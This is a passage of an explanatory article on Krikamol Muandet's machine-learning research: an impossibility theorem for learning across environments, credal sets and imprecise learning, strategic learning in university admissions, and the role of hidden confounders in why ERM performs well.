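|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model b | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A majority vote produces a cycle because a beats b in two environments, b beats c in two, and c beats a in two. Their average errors are equal. Multiplying the errors in environment 1 by ten, perhaps by changing the unit, makes the averages 0.5 for a, 0.8 for b and 1.1 for c, so a wins. Averaging therefore needs errors that are comparable across environments.

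Muandet describes a learning algorithm as a rule that picks one or more models from any set it is given, based on their errors in each environment. The rule must work for every possible table of errors. He then sets out five axioms:

- Internal consistency: a model that the algorithm picks from a large set is also its choice from any smaller set that contains it. If two models tie for best in a small set and the algorithm picks one of them from a larger set, it also picks the other.
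- Pareto optimality: if one model has a lower error than another in every environment, the algorithm prefers it.
- Independence of irrelevant hypotheses: the choice between models does not depend on how other models perform. ("Hypothesis" is another word for a model.)
- Invariance restriction: the choice stays the same if someone replaces the errors rᵢ in any environment i with aᵢ + bᵢ·rᵢ, where bᵢ is positive.
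- Collective intelligence: no single environment always decides which of two models wins.

Majority voting breaks internal consistency, because it leaves no best model in the example. Averaging breaks the invariance restriction. Muandet's theorem is that every rule breaks at least one axiom when there are three or more environments. (The argument also works for two, as it does in Arrow's theorem.)

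The proof follows Arrow's proof and Amartya Sen's later simplification of it. A group of environments is decisive if the algorithm always prefers a model with lower error in all of them, regardless of the errors in other environments.

1. By rescaling and shifting, one can turn any two errors in an environment into any other two in the same order. The invariance restriction and independence therefore leave the algorithm with only the rankings.
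2. By Pareto optimality, the group of all environments is decisive.
3. A group that is decisive for one pair of models is decisive for every pair. This follows from Pareto optimality, independence and internal consistency.
4. Split a decisive group into two parts. In the first part, a is better than both b and c. In the second, both a and c are better than b. The whole group prefers a to b, so the algorithm does too. If it also prefers a to c, the first part is decisive, because no other environment has to agree. If it does not, then c is at least as good as a, and a is better than b, so c must beat b. Only the second part has to agree with that, so the second part is decisive.
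5. Repeat the split until a single environment is decisive, which contradicts collective intelligence.

Without the last axiom, the remaining algorithm is ERM on a single environment, though another environment could still break ties. The axioms don't determine which environment is used, so the choice is arbitrary. If the environments are hospitals or demographic groups, data from one hospital or group determines the model for all of them.

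### How far the theorem binds

Ordinary ERM, which pools the data from all environments, also breaks the invariance restriction because pooling takes a weighted average of the errors. The conclusion is therefore not a defence of ordinary ERM. Muandet sees support for his result in earlier experiments, including *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, where specialised methods struggled to beat ERM. However, ERM in that study trained on pooled data, so those experiments don't test the theorem.

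The invariance restriction is the most reasonable axiom to drop when errors mean the same thing in every environment. If a model misdiagnoses 10% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another, those numbers are comparable, and nobody has a reason to multiply one of them by ten. Averaging only requires that an improvement of one point count equally everywhere, because adding a constant to one environment's errors raises every model's average by the same amount. Choosing the model with the smallest worst-case error requires the error levels themselves to be comparable. In the example, all three models have a worst error of 0.3, but adding 0.5 to the errors in environment 1 makes model a the winner.

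The June 2022 paper's formal version of independence already requires the same choice whenever the rankings are the same, so dropping the invariance restriction alone would not allow averaging. The proof needs only the weaker version in the list above, and under that version dropping the restriction would allow averaging.

Muandet worries that comparisons are often harder than they look. He asks whether a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 would bring the same improvement to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore as to Siriraj Hospital in Thailand. Even with equal error rates, a missed case may do more harm where patients have less access to care. Scores for images and text may have no common scale. Federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay on separate devices or in separate hospitals, usually minimises a weighted sum of local errors. This works in practice, but somebody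 has to choose the weights, and the theorem shows that rankings alone don't provide enough information to do so.

The other axioms are harder to give up. Without Pareto optimality, an algorithm could choose a model that is worse everywhere. Muandet warns that model selection becomes very difficult without internal consistency. If independence is dropped, the choice between two models could depend on a third that nobody intends to use. A designer can also assume that the environments have something in common, such as the same causal relationships, so that the rule no longer has to handle every table of errors. Many domain generalisation methods already make this assumption, but it is hard to test.

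The theorem also leaves out two things that matter for such methods: performance on unseen data, as Muandet acknowledges, and any information an algorithm might use beyond the models' errors. DICA, his own method from 2013, also compares the inputs from each environment.

Later versions made the claim more cautious. The June 2022 abstract describes designing a rational algorithm that learns successfully across different environments as "theoretically impossible". In the workshop version, Muandet (2023) says that doing so requires giving up at least one of the basic properties. By the May 2025 revision, the title had become *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence*, and the abstract describes such learning as "inherently hard" because meaningful comparisons between environments "can be infeasible". This wording is closer to what the theorem supports, since the original paper already had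 a section on ways to escape the impossibility.

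## What is his research group at CISPA trying to achieve?

When he was about to join CISPA in May 2022, Muandet told Theobald that he faced three problems. Learning algorithms have to cope with changes in the data and in how people collect it. Many models have to learn from observational data, which makes them less effective. And as AI systems become part of daily life, people may learn to exploit them, which would change the data the systems rely on. The first two problems continue his work in Tübingen, while the third takes him further into economics.

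### The Rational Intelligence Lab

His group named itself the Rational Intelligence Lab and published a founding statement, the Rational Intelligence Manifesto. CISPA's article about it, Koltermann's *Rational Intelligence Lab*, is undated but was written after Muandet arrived in 2022. CISPA was already using the lab's name in the description of his July 2024 podcast, so the manifesto probably dates from 2023.

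Muandet wrote it with three collaborators. They want to draw on computer science, statistics and economics to build systems that are rational as well as intelligent. He told Koltermann that an AI application can predict accurately and still seem irrational to its users because its behavior makes no sense to them.

CISPA's *Research Group Muandet* page divides the work into prediction, causation and regulation, which roughly match the three problems of 2022. "Regulation" covers how to deploy models fairly and reliably across different settings, and how training should account for manipulation and feedback loops. The group approaches these questions with game theory and mechanism design, the study of designing rules for people who pursue their own interests. Regulation here is a research topic, not a position on any particular AI law.

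In July, Muandet (2026) listed "Multi-agent learning and AI alignment" among six research topics in the notice *Fully-funded PhD and postdoc positions at CISPA, Saarbrücken, Germany*. AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The notice doesn't describe a project on this topic.

### What he means by a rational system

In the September 2026 interview with Theobald, Muandet compares today's models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only part of reality and have to guess the rest. A rational system would account for the limits of its knowledge and answer "I don't know" when it has too little evidence. The skin cancer classifier trained at one hospital doesn't do this, because its predictions are just as confident for skin tones and cameras that were not in its training data.

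He also wants a system to consider several explanations for a pattern. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in summer, for example, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. The system should revise its conclusions in light of new evidence, as a scientist does, and it should resist manipulation. A self-driving car, for instance, should still recognise a stop sign that someone has covered in stickers.

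His example of a loan applicant combines two difficulties. A program that learns from past lending decisions can reproduce the biases of the people who made them. Once applicants know that a program makes the decisions, some will also find ways to game it, so the population it assesses will differ from the one it learned from.

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts when nobody is trying to cheat. Muandet gives the example of a navigation app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers can take a back road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a motorway, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. With 250 drivers on the motorway, the trip takes 25 minutes, so the app recommends it to everyone. If all 1,000 drivers follow the advice, the trip takes 40 minutes. Researchers call this effect performativity. The app could avoid the error by predicting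 how drivers will respond. If it sends 500 each way, both routes take 30 minutes, and the forecast remains true after people act on it.

Muandet doubts that the gap between knowledge and ignorance will ever close, because each answer raises new questions. Each of his group's papers addresses one part of the problem.

### Credal sets and imprecise learning

Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of several thousand tosses. A second coin is bent, and we know only that its chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. The best guess may be 0.5 for both, but that single number doesn't show how much less we know about the second coin.

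A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as possible because the evidence does not single one out. The set for the first coin contains essentially one distribution, and the set for the second contains one for every value from 0.3 to 0.7. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) reviews ways to measure the uncertainty a credal set represents and separates it into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness within each distribution, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is reflected in the extent of the set.

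*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) applies credal sets to models that have to work in new environments. In the earlier example, model 1 had error rates of 4% at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, while model 2 had 8% at both. If a share w of future patients resemble those at B, model 1's error rate is 4 + 26w percent, which is lower than model 2's only if w is below about 15%. When w could be anything from 0 to 1, neither model is better under every distribution in the credal set. ERM on the pooled images still sets w to 10%, hospital B's share of the training data.

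Singh and colleagues argue that this choice belongs to the person who uses the model. An engineer may not know where a hospital will install the software, but the doctor there knows the patients. They therefore train a model h(x, θ) with two inputs: the data x, such as an image, and a setting θ that the user chooses at deployment. (Their paper writes λ for θ.)

The setting, θ, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more cautious users. At θ = 0, the quantity to minimise is the average error across environments, and at θ = 1 it is the error in the worst one. In between, it is the average error over roughly the worst 1 − θ share of environments. If the error rates at five hospitals are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%, this quantity is 10% at θ = 0, 19% at θ = 0.6 and 30% at θ = 1.

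Users could instead have set a weight for each hospital. Singh and colleagues rejected this because such weights are hard to interpret and because a user might favour the hospitals where the model already does well.

One model has to serve every value of θ, so training repeats these steps:

1. Draw several values of θ.
2. For each value, run the model with that setting, measure its error in every environment, and combine the errors as θ prescribes.
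3. Find a small change to the model that reduces the combined errors without making any of them worse.
4. Make the change, and continue until no such change remains.

The method is meant to keep the engineer from having to assume what users want. Minimising the average over all values of θ would be simpler, but giving every value the same weight would be such an assumption.

### The cost of caution

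Considering several distributions at once could make a model less accurate or leave its user without a decision. Singh and colleagues measured how accurately models tell 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour indicates the right answer in some environments and misleads in others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three test environments.

| Method | Colour predicts the answer, as in the majority of training environments | Colour is uninformative | Colour has the opposite meaning |
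|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO, which minimises the worst-case error | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Earlier method with an adjustable setting | 96.0 | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| Imprecise learning | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

VREx, whose level of caution is fixed, scored 23 points lower than ERM in the first environment. Imprecise learning nearly matched ERM there and did far better in the other two. However, its scores come from using a low θ in the first environment and a high θ in the others, which assumes that the user knows which kind of environment they are in. ERM, Group DRO and VREx did not have this information. The earlier adjustable method is the fairer comparison, and imprecise learning's advantage over it is smaller.

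In a second experiment, models learned to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather using one year of data and were tested on the next year's. Regret measured how much worse each model did than one trained for the user's actual preference, taking the preference where that gap was largest. It was 0.42 for imprecise learning, 0.66 for a model trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average.

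In simulated data, a specialised model did best when the engineer had guessed the user's preference correctly, but the flexible model's advantage after a wrong guess was much larger. The flexible model also takes more computing, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to say how cautious they want to be.

Once the user has set θ, h(x, θ) always gives an answer, so indecision is not a problem in practice. But this also means the method doesn't provide the "I don't know" that Muandet wants from a rational system.

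Siu Lun Chau, the paper's second author, worked with Muandet at CISPA and is now at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In *Research Statement*, Chau concludes from this line of work that "the world does not collapse" if a system is more cautious.

Chau and Muandet also worked on comparing credal sets. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) extends tests for comparing two samples so that they can compare two credal sets, each built from several samples, such as data from one group of hospitals. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) is about measuring the distance between imprecise probabilities, much as the MMD does for ordinary distributions.

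### When people respond to the rule

*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil, Chau and Muandet, 2024) studies strategic learning, in which the people being judged change their behaviour in response to the model. In the paper's example, a statistics department and a cybersecurity department compete for students. Each publishes a formula that predicts an applicant's university grades from school grades and the SAT, an American admissions test. Applicants see the formulas and decide where to put their effort, and each department wants the students who enrol to get the best possible grades.

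Suppose only school grades affect university grades, and each extra point at school adds half a point at university. Applicants put effort into each result in proportion to its weight in the admissions formula. With weights of 0.6 on the SAT and 0.8 on school grades, they raise their SAT result by 0.6 points and their school grades by 0.8, so their university grades rise by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The effort on the SAT improves their chances of admission but not their university grades. If the department put a weight of 1 on school grades and none on the SAT, university grades would rise by 0.5.

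The department might still want to use the SAT. A privileged background can raise both SAT scores and university grades, so the SAT helps identify students who will do well anyway. The formula affects both who gets in and what applicants work on, and the best formula for one may be poor for the other. Vo and colleagues show that a department acting in its own interest may choose a formula that discourages useful effort. That formula may also reduce some applicants' chances of admission compared with one based on the true causes.

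To find those causes, a department has to separate the effect of school grades from that of background. Earlier research used the published formula as an instrumental variable, since changing it alters applicants' effort but not their background. This method fails once the department selects students, because it sees university grades only for those who enrol, and a new formula changes which students enrol and therefore their typical background. With two departments, the rival's offers also affect who enrols.

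Vo and colleagues get round this by ranking applicants and multiplying all the weights by the same number. Suppose that a department uses weights of 0.3 on the SAT and 0.4 on school grades, then doubles both. Everyone makes the same extra effort, so the ranking stays the same and students with the same mix of backgrounds get in. Their SAT results rise by 0.3, their school grades by 0.4 and their university grades by 0.2. If a and b are the true effects of the two results, then

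0.3a + 0.4b = 0.2

Repeating this with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 gives 0.4a + 0.3b = 0.15. The solution is a = 0 and b = 0.5, the true effects.

When several departments compete, they all have to rescale their formulas in the same rounds, or one department's changes will affect who enrols at another. The paper proposes that a benevolent regulator set this protocol and also require formulas that do not lower students' results.

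In simulated admissions, the new estimates approached the true effects as the number of rounds grew, while ordinary regression and the earlier instrumental variable method stayed biased. With one department, the average student outcome was 2.530 under the self-interested formula and 2.511 under the causal one, so using the causal formula lowered the department's result by less than 1%.

The method assumes that all applicants respond to a formula in the same way, which is unlikely when some can afford tutors. It also requires changing the formula many times, and few universities would want to revise their admissions criteria that often.

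The group has since looked at what institutions should tell the people they judge. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), which CISPA lists among its 2026 publications, compares types of explanation by whether people who act on them end up worse off.

Another recent paper on the subject, *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside the group but cites the work of Vo and colleagues. It proves that a classifier using only causal features can be free of errors after people have adapted to it, provided that they can improve enough to make their outcome certain. The "alignment" in the title is between the interests of an institution and those of the people it judges.

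### Causes, confounders and ERM

Muandet also works on the mathematical foundations of causation. In *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023), he, Junhyung Park, Simon Buchholz and Schölkopf extend the standard axioms of probability. For each set of variables, they add a rule that gives the distribution of the whole system after someone fixes those variables. Under one axiom, fixing nothing leaves the original distribution unchanged, and under another, the fixed variables keep their assigned values. The framework can describe systems in which variables affect each other in a cycle, which many other frameworks cannot.

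ERM often matches methods designed for distribution shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hidden confounders. Muandet shares senior authorship with his CISPA colleague Rebekka Burkholz, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. One example is predicting which American households receive food stamps. A state's economic policies can influence both household income and who receives the stamps. The relationship between income and receiving them may therefore differ from state to state, and a method that looks for one stable relationship can miss it.

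Suppose one environment contains the points (1, 5) and (2, 6), and another contains (4, 2) and (5, 3). Within each, y rises by 1 when x does, but a line through all four points slopes downwards. Adding each environment's average x (1.5 and 4.5) as an input recovers the upward slope, and the formula y = x + 7 − 2 × (average x) fits every point. Reddy and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation and conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment. This is a marked change from DICA, Muandet's 2013 method, which looked for features that stay the same across environments.

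They tested five methods on tabular benchmark datasets covering subjects such as income, hospital readmission and diabetes. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the ordinary neural network both use ERM. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, first in familiar environments and then in new ones with three sets of features.

| Method | Familiar, all features | New, causal features only | New, causal and arguably causal features | New, all features |
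|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM, which seeks invariant relationships | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The two ERM methods did best in new environments when they had all the features, although the neural network beat Group DRO by only one point. These figures come from the May 2025 version and average five random configurations per method, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage.

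The case for non-causal features is weaker than the paper suggests. Most of the improvement came from adding features that are arguably causal. Adding the remaining features improved XGBoost by 0.3 points and made three of the other four methods slightly worse.

The explanation is also less well supported than the accuracy results. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between environments, and get values around 2 on seven of eight datasets. The true values cannot exceed 1, because the outcomes are yes-or-no and carry at most one bit of information.

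According to their main equation, when there is a hidden confounder, a model's predictions are only as informative as its inputs are within each environment, minus whatever information the model fails to use. This can't be true in general. If nearly every household in one state received food stamps and almost none in another did, data that revealed a household's state would predict very well whether it received them, even if the data contained no information about differences within a state.

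The advice to use more features seems to conflict with the work on strategic learning, which favours causal features. The right choice depends largely on whether people can change the features and have a reason to. A university that rewards SAT scores encourages applicants to spend time on the test. A model that estimates how many households receive food stamps can use clues about state policy more safely, because the households have no reason to change them.
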